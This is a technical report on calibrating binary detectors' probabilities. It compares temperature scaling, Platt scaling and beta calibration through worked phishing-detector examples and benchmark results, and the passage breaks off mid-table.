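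Temperature scaling keeps the predicted class, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but decisions at other thresholds can change. This matters when misses are much worse than false alarms, because the cost-based threshold is then far below 0.5. The probabilities can also be inaccurate even when decisions at 0.5 don't change. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (Khandale, 2026) varied T from 0.25 to 5 on eight binary image tasks and computed the average of min(p, 1 − p), which is the error rate the detector would have at a threshold of 0.5 if its probabilities were right. On the task of separating animals from man-made objects, this average ranged from 0.15% to 19%, while the actual error rate stayed at 1.45%.

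The larger problem is the missing intercept. Take the earlier example of 1,000 messages with miscalibrated raw scores. Minimising log loss on these messages gives T = 0.72:

| Messages | True share of attacks | Raw score | After scaling | T needed for this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.64 |

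All four raw scores are too high. Lowering the scores above 0.5 takes a temperature above 1, but lowering those below 0.5 takes a temperature below 1. The 900 low-scoring messages dominate the fit, so the fitted temperature is below 1 and pushes the two highest scores further above the true probabilities. The calibration error in the Brier score falls only from 0.0048 to 0.0038. At the cost-based threshold of 0.1, the detector flags the same 100 messages as before, and the precision estimated from their probabilities is still 64%, compared with a true precision of 46%. Correcting the four groups requires lowering their logits by 1.0 to 2.4, which an intercept could do approximately but a temperature can't.

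## How does beta calibration work, and what do its three parameters do?

Beta calibration turns a score s into a probability p whose log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c.

Beta calibration fits the constants a, b and c to the calibration set. Unlike temperature scaling, it can multiply low and high logits by different numbers, and it has an intercept, c.

### Where the formula comes from

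Platt scaling is exactly right when the detector's outputs for positives and for negatives follow normal distributions with the same variance. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, point out that this is an odd assumption for scores between 0 and 1, because a normal distribution also covers numbers below 0 and above 1. They replaced it with the beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

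s^(α−1) · (1 − s)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive. Raising α moves scores toward 1, and raising β moves them toward 0. If both are below 1, the scores pile up at the two ends.

Let the scores of positives have constants α₁ and β₁, and those of negatives α₀ and β₀. The likelihood ratio says how much more common a score is among positives than among negatives. Dividing one density by the other gives

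likelihood ratio = e^c · s^a / (1 − s)^b, with a = α₁ − α₀ and b = β₀ − β₁.

The factor e^c combines the constants that make each density integrate to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input is positive are the likelihood ratio times the odds given by the base rate. Kull and colleagues assume a base rate of 50%, which makes the base-rate odds 1, so p = 1 / (1 + 1/likelihood ratio). At any other base rate, c also includes the log-odds of the base rate. Fitting c on labelled data includes this term automatically.

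Suppose the scores of positives have density 2s (α = 2, β = 1) and those of negatives have density 3(1 − s)² (α = 1, β = 3). The likelihood ratio is 2s / (3(1 − s)²), so a = 1, b = 2 and, if half of all inputs are positive, c = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41. A score of 0.9 is 60 times as common among positives as among negatives, so an input with that score has a 98% chance of being positive. If only 1% of inputs are positive, c drops to −5.00 and the chance falls to 38%.

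The scores don't have to follow beta distributions. Multiplying both densities by the same function of s leaves their ratio unchanged, so many other pairs of distributions lead to the same map. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017), a longer version of the paper, shows this with random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. On two datasets, even the best-fitting beta distributions matched the negatives' scores poorly, yet the probabilities computed from those distributions were close to those from beta calibration.

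One reason to fit a, b and c directly is that the two distributions, if estimated first, can imply that a higher score means a lower chance of being positive. This happened among the high scores for one dataset in the longer paper.

### Fitting the three constants

Logistic regression is a standard method that models log-odds as a weighted sum of features plus an intercept, and chooses the weights that minimise log loss. The formula for beta calibration has this form, with ln s and −ln(1 − s) as the features, so ordinary logistic regression software can fit it:

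1. Move any calibration score of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward, so that both logarithms are finite.
2. Compute the two features, ln s and −ln(1 − s), for each calibration example.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the two features. The weights are a and b, and the intercept is c.
4. If a or b is negative, set it to zero, drop its feature and fit again.
5. For each new score, compute a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c and apply the sigmoid.

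As with temperature scaling, the log loss is convex, in this case jointly in a, b and c. Fitting the intercept c makes the calibrated probabilities add up to the number of positives in the calibration set.

Step 4 keeps the map from reversing the order of the scores. As s rises, the log-odds change at the rate a/s + b/(1 − s). The first term dominates near 0 and the second near 1, so a negative a makes the probability fall as the lowest scores rise, and a negative b makes it fall as the highest scores rise. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) gives a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 as the exact condition for an increasing map. If at least one of them is also positive, no two different scores get the same probability, and the AUROC stays the same.

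Kull and colleagues never got a negative weight in their experiments, but a small calibration set can produce one. Take ten inputs at each of the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, of which 2, 3 and 9 are positive. The unconstrained fit has a = −0.41, b = 2.04 and c = −2.55. It matches the share of positives at each score exactly, but it maps a score of 0.01 to a probability of 35% and a score of 0.1 to only 20%. Refitting with a set to zero gives 14% and 17% instead. Because the loss is convex, this refit has the lowest loss of any fit in which neither weight is negative, provided that the refitted b isn't negative.

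Another option is to fit the logarithms of a and b, which keeps both positive. Viti and Holler (2026) do this in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* when calibrating models that label each pixel of an image as foreground or background.

### What each constant does

The roles of the constants are easier to see in terms of the logit z. Define softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x). Since s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), ln s equals −softplus(−z) and −ln(1 − s) equals softplus(z), so

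log-odds = −a·softplus(−z) + b·softplus(z) + c.

Softplus is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to x for large positive ones: softplus(−5) is 0.007 and softplus(5) is 5.007. The log-odds are therefore close to a·z + c for very low scores and b·z + c for very high scores. In between, the slope with respect to z is exactly

a·(1 − s) + b·s,

an average of a and b weighted by the score. At a score of 0.1 it is 90% a and 10% b. On the logit scale, then, the map looks like two straight lines joined by a smooth bend centred on a raw score of 0.5. The constant a works like 1/T for low scores, b works like 1/T for high scores, and c shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which multiplies the odds by e^c.

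| Raw score | a = 1, b = 1, c = −2 | a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0 | a = 2, b = 0.5, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the map lowers 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. A temperature of 2 would also lower 0.99 to 0.91, but it would raise 0.01 to 0.09. The beta map therefore suits a detector that is overconfident only when it gives high scores. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, every score falls, with low scores moving toward 0 and high scores toward the middle. The detector in the 1,000-message example needed its scores corrected in these directions.

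At a raw score of 0.5, the calibrated log-odds are c + (b − a)·ln 2, which equals c only when a = b. The (b − a)·ln 2 term is why 0.5 becomes 0.41 in the third column even though c is zero. Kull and colleagues therefore also describe the map by its midpoint m, the raw score that it turns into 0.5. In terms of m, c = b·ln(1 − m) − a·ln m.

If a and b are equal and above 1, the curve of calibrated probability against raw score is a sigmoid, flat near the ends and steep in the middle, which corrects underconfidence. If they are equal and below 1, it is an inverse sigmoid, steep near the ends and flat in the middle, which corrects overconfidence. If both equal 1, the curve is the diagonal when c = 0 and bows above or below it otherwise. Unequal values of a and b make the two ends of the curve behave differently, most visibly when one value is above 1 and the other below.

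Different types of classifier need calibration maps with different shapes. On a heart-disease dataset, Kull and colleagues found that naive Bayes, logistic regression and a small neural network tended to push scores toward 0 and 1, while a support vector machine tended to pull them toward 0.5.

### What the map can't correct

The slope on the logit scale moves steadily from a to b as the score rises. Beta calibration therefore can't fully correct a detector that is overconfident at both ends but accurate in the middle, which would need a slope near 1 in the middle and a lower one on both sides. Silva Filho and colleagues call this limited range of shapes the method's main drawback, and suggest non-parametric methods, such as isotonic regression, for detectors that need a more complicated correction.

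The position of the bend can also be a problem when almost all scores are low. The attacks that Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.0107. At that score, −ln(1 − s) is 0.011, so changing b from 1 to 2 changes the log-odds by only 0.011. Such inputs provide almost no information about b, so its estimate depends on the few inputs with higher scores. For the low-scoring inputs, the map is practically a·z + c.

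Quadratic scaling also has three parameters and gives log-odds of q·z² + a·z + c, where z is the logit. Berta and colleagues derived it from normally distributed logits with unequal variances. Unless q is zero, its slope keeps changing as the logit grows, whereas the slope of beta calibration levels off. The quadratic curve therefore eventually changes direction, which reverses the order of the scores beyond that point.

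### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling as special cases

Setting a = b leaves a·(ln s − ln(1 − s)) + c, which is a·z + c. Several familiar maps are therefore restricted versions of beta calibration:

| Restriction | Log-odds | Constants to fit | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1, c = 0 | z | 0 | identity (no change) |
| a = b, c = 0 | a·z | 1 | temperature scaling with T = 1/a |
| a = b | a·z + c | 2 | Platt scaling on logits |
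| c = (a − b)·ln 2 | as in the full map | 2 | beta calibration that leaves 0.5 at 0.5 |
| none | as in the full map | 3 | beta calibration |

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) estimates the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task, trying the full map and all three restricted versions that have parameters to fit.

The full beta family includes every temperature-scaling map, so the best beta map never has a higher log loss on the calibration set than the best temperature. It can have a higher log loss on new inputs, because its extra parameters may have fitted noise.

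The intercept c is needed for the detector that outputs 0.6 where half the inputs are positive and 0.9 where 99% are. Setting a = b = 2.56 and c = −1.04 corrects both scores, which no temperature can do. Platt scaling on logits is enough here because a and b don't need to differ.

Because the beta family contains the identity, fitting it to an already calibrated detector can leave the scores nearly unchanged. Kull and colleagues use this to build a statistical test of calibration from the distance between the fitted map and the identity. Platt scaling applied to the raw score s can't reproduce the identity, because its log-odds, γ·s + δ, run only from δ to γ + δ as s goes from 0 to 1, while the identity's log-odds run from minus infinity to infinity. Platt scaling therefore makes a perfectly calibrated detector worse.

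### A detector that counts the same evidence several times

Kull and colleagues give an example in which the right constants follow from the cause of the overconfidence. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats its features as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose it receives k copies of one feature, whose value x is already a calibrated probability. It counts the same evidence k times and outputs

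s = x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k).

The odds of s are the odds of x raised to the power k, so the correct calibration map takes the k-th root of the odds of s. This is equivalent to beta calibration with a = b = 1/k and c = 0, or temperature scaling with T = k. With three copies of a feature whose value is 0.8, the odds rise from 4 to 64 and the score rises from 0.8 to 0.985. Taking the cube root returns the odds to 4 and the probability to 0.8.

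Setting c = 0 is correct only when the base rate is 50%. With k copies of a feature, naive Bayes counts the feature k times but the base rate only once, so the correct intercept is (1 − 1/k) times the log-odds of the base rate. With three copies and a base rate of 1%, the intercept is −3.06. At that base rate, an input whose feature value is 24.75 times as common among positives as among negatives has a 20% chance of being positive, but the classifier cubes that ratio and gives the input a score of 0.994. Beta calibration with a = b = 1/3 and c = −3.06 returns the probability to 20%, while temperature scaling with T = 3 would give 84%.

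### Extreme scores, few scores and reversed signs

A score of exactly 0 or 1 makes one of the features infinite, so the software has to replace it with a nearby value, which is called clipping. The choice of limit can affect the fit. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), a study of language models as judges, clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so ln s is never below −6.9. Berta and colleagues' software for classifiers with many classes allows log-probabilities down to about −90.

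Suppose one positive in a calibration set of 1,000 has a score of exactly 0, perhaps because someone mislabelled it. With a = 1 and c = 0, this example adds about 0.09 to the average log loss under the looser limit and 0.007 under the tighter one. Always predicting the base rate gives an average log loss of 0.056 when 1% of inputs are positive, so under the looser limit this one example could flatten the map for all low scores. But the tighter limit makes all scores below 0.001 the same, so a threshold can no longer separate those inputs.

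Working from logits, where they are available, avoids some of this clipping. In 32-bit floating point, a logit above about 17 produces a score of exactly 1, although a logit of −80 still produces a score above 0. Computing softplus(z) directly from the logit z keeps the information that rounding would lose.

Beta calibration can easily overfit when a detector produces few distinct scores, even if none of them is extreme. Its three parameters can exactly match the observed share of positives at three scores, including the noise. In the earlier example of thirty inputs, ten each at scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the fit is the identity if 1, 5 and 9 of the inputs are positive. Changing one positive label at 0.5 to negative changes the fit to a = 0.60, b = 1.40 and c = −0.96, which maps a new score of 0.01 to 0.024 instead of 0.01. With only two distinct scores, infinitely many combinations of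 a, b and c fit equally well, and they map every other score differently.

Papers also differ in the sign they give b. Li uses a·ln s + b·ln(1 − s) + c, so the identity is a = 1, b = −1, c = 0, and Platt scaling on logits is b = −a. In the formula with the minus sign, those identity values would give scores of 0.1 and 0.9 the same probability, 0.083. A quick way to check which convention a program uses is to run a few scores through its map with these values and see whether they come out unchanged.

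### Pulling the fit toward the identity

A penalty can keep a small calibration set from moving the constants too far. Instead of minimising log loss alone, the fit minimises

average log loss + λ · (distance of a, b and c from 1, 1 and 0).

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary fit, and with a very large λ the scores barely change. For values in between, the constants move away from the identity map only as far as the improvement in log loss justifies. Logistic regression software usually pulls weights toward zero, which is a poor choice here because a = b = 0 gives every input the same probability.

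Li averages two measures of the distance. The first is the sum of absolute differences, |a − 1| + |b − 1| + |c| in this report's notation, which can keep a constant exactly at its identity value. The second is the sum of squared differences, which mainly discourages large changes. Li sets λ to 0.01.

Even this light penalty can be too strong when positives are rare, because the correct c may be far from zero. For example, if a detector scores every input 0.5, 1% of inputs are positive, and a and b are fixed at 1, the correct c is −4.6. With Li's penalty added to the average log loss, the c that minimizes the total is about −3.05, so the calibrated detector reports 4.5% instead of 1%. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because neither the average loss nor the penalty depends on its size. Leaving c out of the penalty would solve the problem in this example.

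Berta and colleagues handle both issues differently in their multiclass method. They apply temperature scaling first and then penalise departures from its result, so with little data the calibration stays close to temperature scaling rather than to the raw scores. They also weaken the penalty as the calibration set grows.

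## What happens when both methods are fitted to the same detector?

Temperature scaling and beta calibration can produce very different probabilities from the same calibration set. In this invented example, a phishing detector gives only three different logits to the 1,000 messages in its calibration set:

| Logit | Raw score | Messages | Phishing | Share phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 |
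| 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

All three raw scores are too high, the lowest by less than 0.01 and the other two by 0.30 and 0.38.

### Fitting the temperature

At the best temperature, the average of z · (p − Y) is zero. Messages with a logit of 0 add nothing to this average, so they have no influence on T. Let q = sigmoid(4/T) be the scaled probability at a logit of 4. The probability at −4 is then 1 − q, and the condition becomes

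4 · (100q − 60) − 4 · (800(1 − q) − 8) = 0,

which simplifies to 900q = 852, or q = 0.947.

The detector puts 852 of these 900 messages on the correct side of 0.5: 792 harmless ones at −4 and 60 phishing ones at 4. Temperature scaling therefore sets the detector's confidence in the 900 messages equal to their pooled accuracy, 852/900 = 0.947. Solving sigmoid(4/T) = 0.947 gives 4/T = ln(852/48) = 2.88, so T = 1.39.

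Temperature scaling gives probabilities of 0.053, 0.5 and 0.947, while the true shares of positives are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60. The pooled accuracy of 94.7% combines a group where the detector is right 99% of the time with one where it is right 60% of the time. Correcting the first group would require a temperature of 0.87, and the second 9.9.

Guo and colleagues derive temperature scaling from this same condition. Of all the probabilities that satisfy it, temperature scaling gives those with the highest entropy, the most uncertain ones. But the condition is a single equation, so an error at −4 can offset an error at 4.

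Mattei and Loureiro describe another way to choose T, which is to make the average confidence over the calibration set equal the accuracy. If the detector flags messages that score exactly 0.5, this gives T = 1.70 here. The probability at the lowest logit then rises to 0.087, even further from 0.01.

### Fitting beta calibration

Beta calibration has three constants, so it can try to match all three shares. Putting ln s and −ln(1 − s) for each raw score on the left, and the log-odds of each true share on the right, gives

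−4.018a + 0.018b + c = −4.595

−0.693a + 0.693b + c = −1.386

−0.018a + 4.018b + c = 0.405.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and the second from the third, removes c:

3.325a + 0.675b = 3.209

0.675a + 3.325b = 1.792.

The solution is a = 0.892, b = 0.358 and c = −1.016. Neither weight is negative, so the map never reverses the order of the scores. It reproduces the shares 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60 exactly, so no other map can have a lower log loss on these messages.

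The constant a is close to 1, so the map only slightly changes the spacing between low logits. The constant b compresses high logits about as much as a temperature of 2.8 would. The intercept c lowers all the log-odds by about 1, which multiplies the odds by 0.36.

### How much of the difference comes from the intercept

Platt scaling on logits has an intercept but only one slope. The true log-odds rise by 0.80 per unit of logit between logits of −4 and 0, and by 0.45 between 0 and 4. The fitted slope is 0.60, which lies between the two, and the fitted intercept is −1.85.

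| Map | p at −4 | p at 0 | p at 4 | Log loss | ECE | Expected phishing messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.278 | 0.075 | 163 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.257 | 0.099 | 187 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.014 | 0.135 | 0.632 | 0.164 | 0.013 | 88 |
| Beta calibration | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.162 | 0 | 88 |

The ECE is for the probability of phishing, with each score in its own bin. The last column is the sum of the probabilities for all 1,000 messages, of which 88 are actually phishing.

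All of these maps are one-to-one, so they have the same refinement error. Beta calibration has no calibration error on these data, so its log loss of 0.162 is the refinement error. The calibration error of each other map is its log loss minus 0.162. Temperature scaling removes about 18% of the raw scores' calibration error, and Platt scaling removes about 98%. Most of beta calibration's advantage over temperature scaling in this example therefore comes from having an intercept, and letting a and b differ adds little.

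### Why log loss falls while ECE rises

Temperature scaling lowers the log loss from 0.278 to 0.257 but raises the ECE from 0.075 to 0.099. It lowers the probability at a score of 4 by 0.035, toward the true share at that score, and raises the probability at −4 by 0.035, away from the true share there. The ECE rises because it weights these equal changes by the number of messages, and there are eight times as many messages at −4.

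Log loss depends much more on confident mistakes. Each of the 40 harmless messages at a logit of 4 adds 4.02 to the total before scaling and 2.93 after, which lowers the total by about 43. Each of the 792 harmless messages at −4 adds 0.037 more than before, which raises it by about 29. The phishing messages lower it by about 6 more, mostly because the eight at −4 now have a higher probability.

Temperature scaling lowers the confidence version of ECE, which pools flagged and unflagged messages, from 0.062 to 0.030. Readers of a paper that reported only this version would conclude that it had halved the calibration error, even though the probabilities of phishing had become less accurate on average.

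Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that the absolute gap used in ECE is not a "proper" calibration error, meaning one that comes from splitting a proper loss into calibration and refinement. ECE and log loss can therefore disagree, and here they favour opposite corrections. ECE is lowest at a temperature of 0.87, which makes the scores more extreme. The resulting probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, with an ECE of 0.069, but the log loss is 0.299, worse than that of the raw scores.

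Berta and colleagues recommend ranking calibration methods by a proper loss and using ECE only as a diagnostic. That would rank temperature scaling above the raw scores here. Whether an operator should accept that ranking depends on the costs of false positives and false negatives.

### Comparing the decisions

Log loss can be written as a weighted total of decision costs over all thresholds. In the formula that Plaud and colleagues use, a false alarm at threshold t costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, which are the costs that make t the cost-based threshold:

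log loss = ∫₀¹ (average cost at threshold t) / (t(1 − t)) dt.

Temperature scaling changes the detector's decisions in only two ranges of t:

- **Between 0.947 and 0.982**, the detector no longer flags the 100 messages at a logit of 4. This is an improvement, because 40% of them are harmless and a false alarm costs at least 18 times as much as a miss at these thresholds. It lowers the log loss by 0.041.
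- **Between 0.018 and 0.053**, the detector starts flagging the 800 messages at −4. This is a mistake, because only 1% of them are phishing and flagging them pays only at thresholds up to 0.01. It raises the log loss by 0.020.

The net reduction is 0.021. Everywhere else, temperature scaling leads to the same decisions as the raw scores. The table shows the total cost for five pairs of costs, with the detector flagging a message when its probability reaches the cost-based threshold:

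| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.968 | 1,228 | 88 | 88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 188 | 188 | 88 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 416 | 416 | 316 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.032 | 360 | 912 | 360 |

Silva Filho and colleagues also use the costs in the second row to illustrate a cost-based threshold. After temperature scaling, the detector flags the 100 messages at a logit of 4, because their probability of 0.947 is above the threshold of 0.8. The 40 false alarms cost 160 and the 28 misses cost 28, totaling 188. After beta calibration, the same messages have a probability of 0.60, so the detector flags nothing and the 88 misses cost 88.

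With a cost of 3 per false alarm and 7 per miss, the two methods lead to different decisions about the messages at a logit of 0. Temperature scaling gives them a probability of 0.5, above the threshold of 0.3, so the detector flags 200 messages. The 120 false alarms cost 360 and the 8 misses cost 56. Beta calibration gives the same messages a probability of 0.20, so the detector flags only the 100 highest-scoring messages. The 40 false alarms cost 120 and the 28 misses cost 196.

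At a threshold of 0.1, the detector flags the same 200 messages with either method, so the decisions are equally good. But temperature scaling still gives less accurate probabilities. The flagged messages have an average probability of 0.72 after temperature scaling and 0.40 after beta calibration, and 40% of them are true positives.

In the last row, where a miss is weighted 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, temperature scaling makes the decisions much worse. The detector flags all 1,000 messages, and the weighted error total rises from 360 to 912. An operator with those priorities would do better with the raw scores, despite their higher log loss.

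Platt scaling gives the same costs as beta calibration in all five rows, but higher costs at some other thresholds. For example, if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 5, the threshold is 0.167. Platt scaling gives the middle group a probability of 0.135, so the group is not flagged and the total cost is 180, compared with 160 for beta calibration. Temperature scaling also has a total cost of 160, because its probability of 0.5 for the middle group is far too high but still correctly above the threshold.

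An operator may instead set a limit on the false-positive rate. With a limit of 5%, the detector may flag at most 45 of the 912 harmless messages. Both methods keep the messages in the same order, so with either one the detector flags the 100 messages at a logit of 4. These are 60 of the 88 phishing messages and 40 harmless ones, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Flagging the middle group as well would raise the rate to 13.2%. The operator still has to choose a threshold that suits the calibration method, because 0.7 selects these 100 messages after temperature scaling but none after beta calibration.

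### Limits of the example

Beta calibration is guaranteed an ECE of zero here because its three constants can fit three points exactly and the evaluation uses the same messages as the fit. Kull and colleagues warn that a map with perfect calibration on the data used to fit it will usually overfit. If every message had a different score, such a map would output only 0 and 1.

The shares of 0.20 and 0.60 each come from 100 messages, so their standard errors are about 0.04 and 0.05. Beta calibration would probably be off by similar amounts on new messages. Temperature scaling's errors for these two groups are 0.30 and 0.35, which are far too large to be sampling noise. The evidence that beta calibration is better than Platt scaling is weaker. If a and b were equal, a gap in log loss at least as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

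Isotonic regression and quadratic scaling would also fit the three shares exactly. The calibrator that Viti and Holler use replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin, so it would do the same if each score had its own bin. These methods can still give different probabilities for new scores. For a message with a logit of 8, beta calibration gives a probability of 86%, quadratic scaling 69% and isotonic regression 60%. The calibration set has no messages with logits above 4, so it can't show which probability is closest to the true one.

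The example is also deliberately asymmetric so that the two methods differ. If 50 of the messages at a logit of 0 and 99 of those at a logit of 4 were phishing, the shares would be 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99. Temperature scaling would then fit them exactly with T = 0.87. Beta calibration would find the same map, with a = b = 1.15 and c = 0, so its two extra constants would not improve the fit.

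## Which method has done better in experiments?

In tests on 1,159 binary classifiers, beta calibration did slightly better on average than temperature scaling. Platt scaling on logits did about as well as beta calibration. Platt scaling and beta calibration both have an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks, so the intercept probably matters more than beta calibration's separate slopes for low and high scores.

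### The CalArena benchmark

The tests come from *CalArena*, for which Berta and colleagues gathered stored predictions from models that other researchers had already trained. Each experiment pairs one model with one dataset. They fitted every calibration method to the model's predictions on a validation set and measured its effect on a separate test set. The binary experiments fall into three collections:

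- TabRepo has 832 experiments, with eight widely used types of model (such as logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees) on 104 datasets of tabular data.
- TabArena has 314 experiments, with 11 newer and stronger models for tabular data on 30 datasets.
- The vision collection has 13 experiments. Eight use medical images (breast ultrasound scans and chest X-rays), and five use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose ten classes Berta and colleagues merged into animals and machines.

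Berta and colleagues mainly measure the drop in Brier score on the test set. No calibration map can lower refinement error, so any drop must come from a lower calibration error. The measure also penalises methods that merge scores whose differences are useful. They prefer the Brier score to log loss because a single prediction can make log loss infinite.

The table gives the average drop, multiplied by 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

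| Collection | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling on logits | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | 0.24 ± 0.39 | 0.30 ± 0.39 | 0.34 ± 0.39 |
| TabArena | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.25 ± 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.48 |
| Vision | 2.81 ± 1.45 | 3.39 ± 1.53 | 3.17 ± 1.50 |

Beta calibration does slightly better than temperature scaling in all three rows. On TabRepo the difference in Brier score is 0.0010, which is the calibration error of a detector whose probabilities are all wrong by about 3 percentage points (0.032² ≈ 0.0010). In the invented phishing example, the drops would be 0.11 for temperature scaling, 2.31 for Platt scaling and 2.36 for beta calibration. The average real detector in these collections is much less lopsided than the phishing detector.

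All three methods help far more on images than on tabular data. On the vision collection, beta calibration's average drop of 0.0317 is equivalent to removing an error of 18 percentage points from every prediction. On TabRepo, the equivalent is about 6 points.

Berta and colleagues also computed each method's winrate, the share of competing methods that it beats in an average experiment. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration had the highest winrates averaged over the three collections. On TabRepo, however, the highest winrate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the raw scores. Since the average Brier score still fell, a minority of the experiments probably produced most of the gain. One reason may be that, for TabRepo, Berta and colleagues chose the version of each model with the lowest log loss on validation data, which favours versions that are already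 well calibrated.

### How much the intercept contributes

Platt scaling on logits adds an intercept to temperature scaling, and beta calibration adds a second slope as well, so comparing the three shows roughly how much each addition helps. The intercept accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 difference between temperature scaling and beta calibration on TabRepo, and for the whole difference on TabArena. On the vision collection, Platt scaling did better than beta calibration, so the second slope brought no average gain there.

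The Kuiper measure, another of the benchmark's metrics, isolates the effect of the intercept more clearly. It is computed without bins, from a running total of the label minus the predicted probability over the test inputs, sorted by score. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest values of that total, including its starting value of zero, divided by the number of inputs. The total ends at the number of positives minus the sum of the probabilities, so the measure is at least the gap between the share of positives and the average probability. Fitting an intercept closes that gap on the calibration set, but fitting a temperature may not.

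The next table gives the average improvement in the Kuiper measure and in log loss, again multiplied by 100:

| Collection | Measure | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling on logits | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | Kuiper | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| TabArena | Kuiper | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Vision | Kuiper | 1.72 | 2.39 | 2.33 |
| TabRepo | Log loss | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| TabArena | Log loss | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
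| Vision | Log loss | 102.49 | 102.37 | 111.55 |

On TabRepo, temperature scaling hardly changed the Kuiper measure. The intercept accounts for 80% of beta calibration's advantage on TabRepo and 96% on TabArena. This result matters more than the small differences in Brier score for an operator who wants to estimate the number of positives by adding up probabilities.

The results for ensemble temperature scaling complicate the explanation. This method takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probability, the raw probability and 0.5, with weights fitted to the calibration set. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it has no intercept and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Yet on TabRepo it lowered the Brier score by 0.35, slightly more than beta calibration did. The constant 0.5 in the average may have helped by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1. On TabArena, the method lowered the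 Brier score by only 0.17, compared with 0.25 for Platt scaling and beta calibration, and its Kuiper improvement was smaller than theirs in all three collections.

Log loss gives a less consistent ranking. Temperature scaling is ahead of beta calibration by 0.0004 on TabRepo and behind it by 0.0020 on TabArena. Both differences are much smaller than the confidence intervals, which are about ±0.024.

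The log losses for the vision collection are hard to believe. Another method in the benchmark, CDF-Spline, lowered log loss there by an average of 1.95. Log loss can't be negative, so the raw scores must have had an average log loss of at least 1.95. Temperature scaling would then have left at least 0.92 and beta calibration at least 0.83, both worse than the 0.69 a detector gets by always answering 0.5. The calibration maps may have transferred very badly from the validation images to the test images. Or the CDF-Spline figure may be wrong, because that method takes its probabilities from the slope of a fitted curve, and a slope can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

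### How certain the differences are

The confidence intervals in the first table are wide, and on both tabular collections they include zero for all three methods, so these averages alone don't establish that calibration helps a typical tabular classifier. For the Kuiper measure on TabRepo, the intervals exclude zero for Platt scaling (0.35 ± 0.31) and beta calibration (0.43 ± 0.31) but not for temperature scaling (0.03 ± 0.46).

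These intervals describe each method's improvement over the raw scores, not the difference between two methods, which matters when choosing between them. Most of the width comes from variation between datasets, because some models need a large correction and others almost none, whichever method is used. Subtracting one method's result from the other's within each experiment would remove much of that variation, so overlapping intervals don't mean that the methods are equally good. The benchmark's tables don't include these paired differences.

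Berta and colleagues did run paired tests based on ranks. In each experiment they ranked the 20 methods (counting the raw scores as one), averaged the ranks, and used a Nemenyi test to decide which averages differ significantly. They present the results as critical difference diagrams, in which a horizontal line joins methods that the test can't tell apart. With k methods and N experiments, two average ranks must differ by at least

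q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is about 3.54 for 20 methods at the 5% level. With the 13 vision experiments, the required difference is 8.2 places out of 20, so the test can separate only very good methods from very bad ones. With 832 experiments it is about 1.0 place. That second figure is probably too lenient, because each TabRepo dataset appears up to eight times, with a different model each time, and results on the same data are likely to resemble each other. Counting the 104 datasets instead would raise the required difference to 2.9 places.

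The vision intervals have a similar weakness, because Berta and colleagues computed them as if the 13 experiments were independent, although the images come from only three datasets. Ranks also ignore the size of a difference, so beating another method by 0.00001 counts as much as beating it by 0.01.

### Why ECE would pick a different winner

The choice of measure matters more than the choice between temperature scaling and beta calibration. These are the results for several methods on TabRepo, where positive numbers are improvements:

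| Method | Brier score × 100 | ECE × 100 | Log loss × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile binning | −0.44 | 2.45 | −12.51 |
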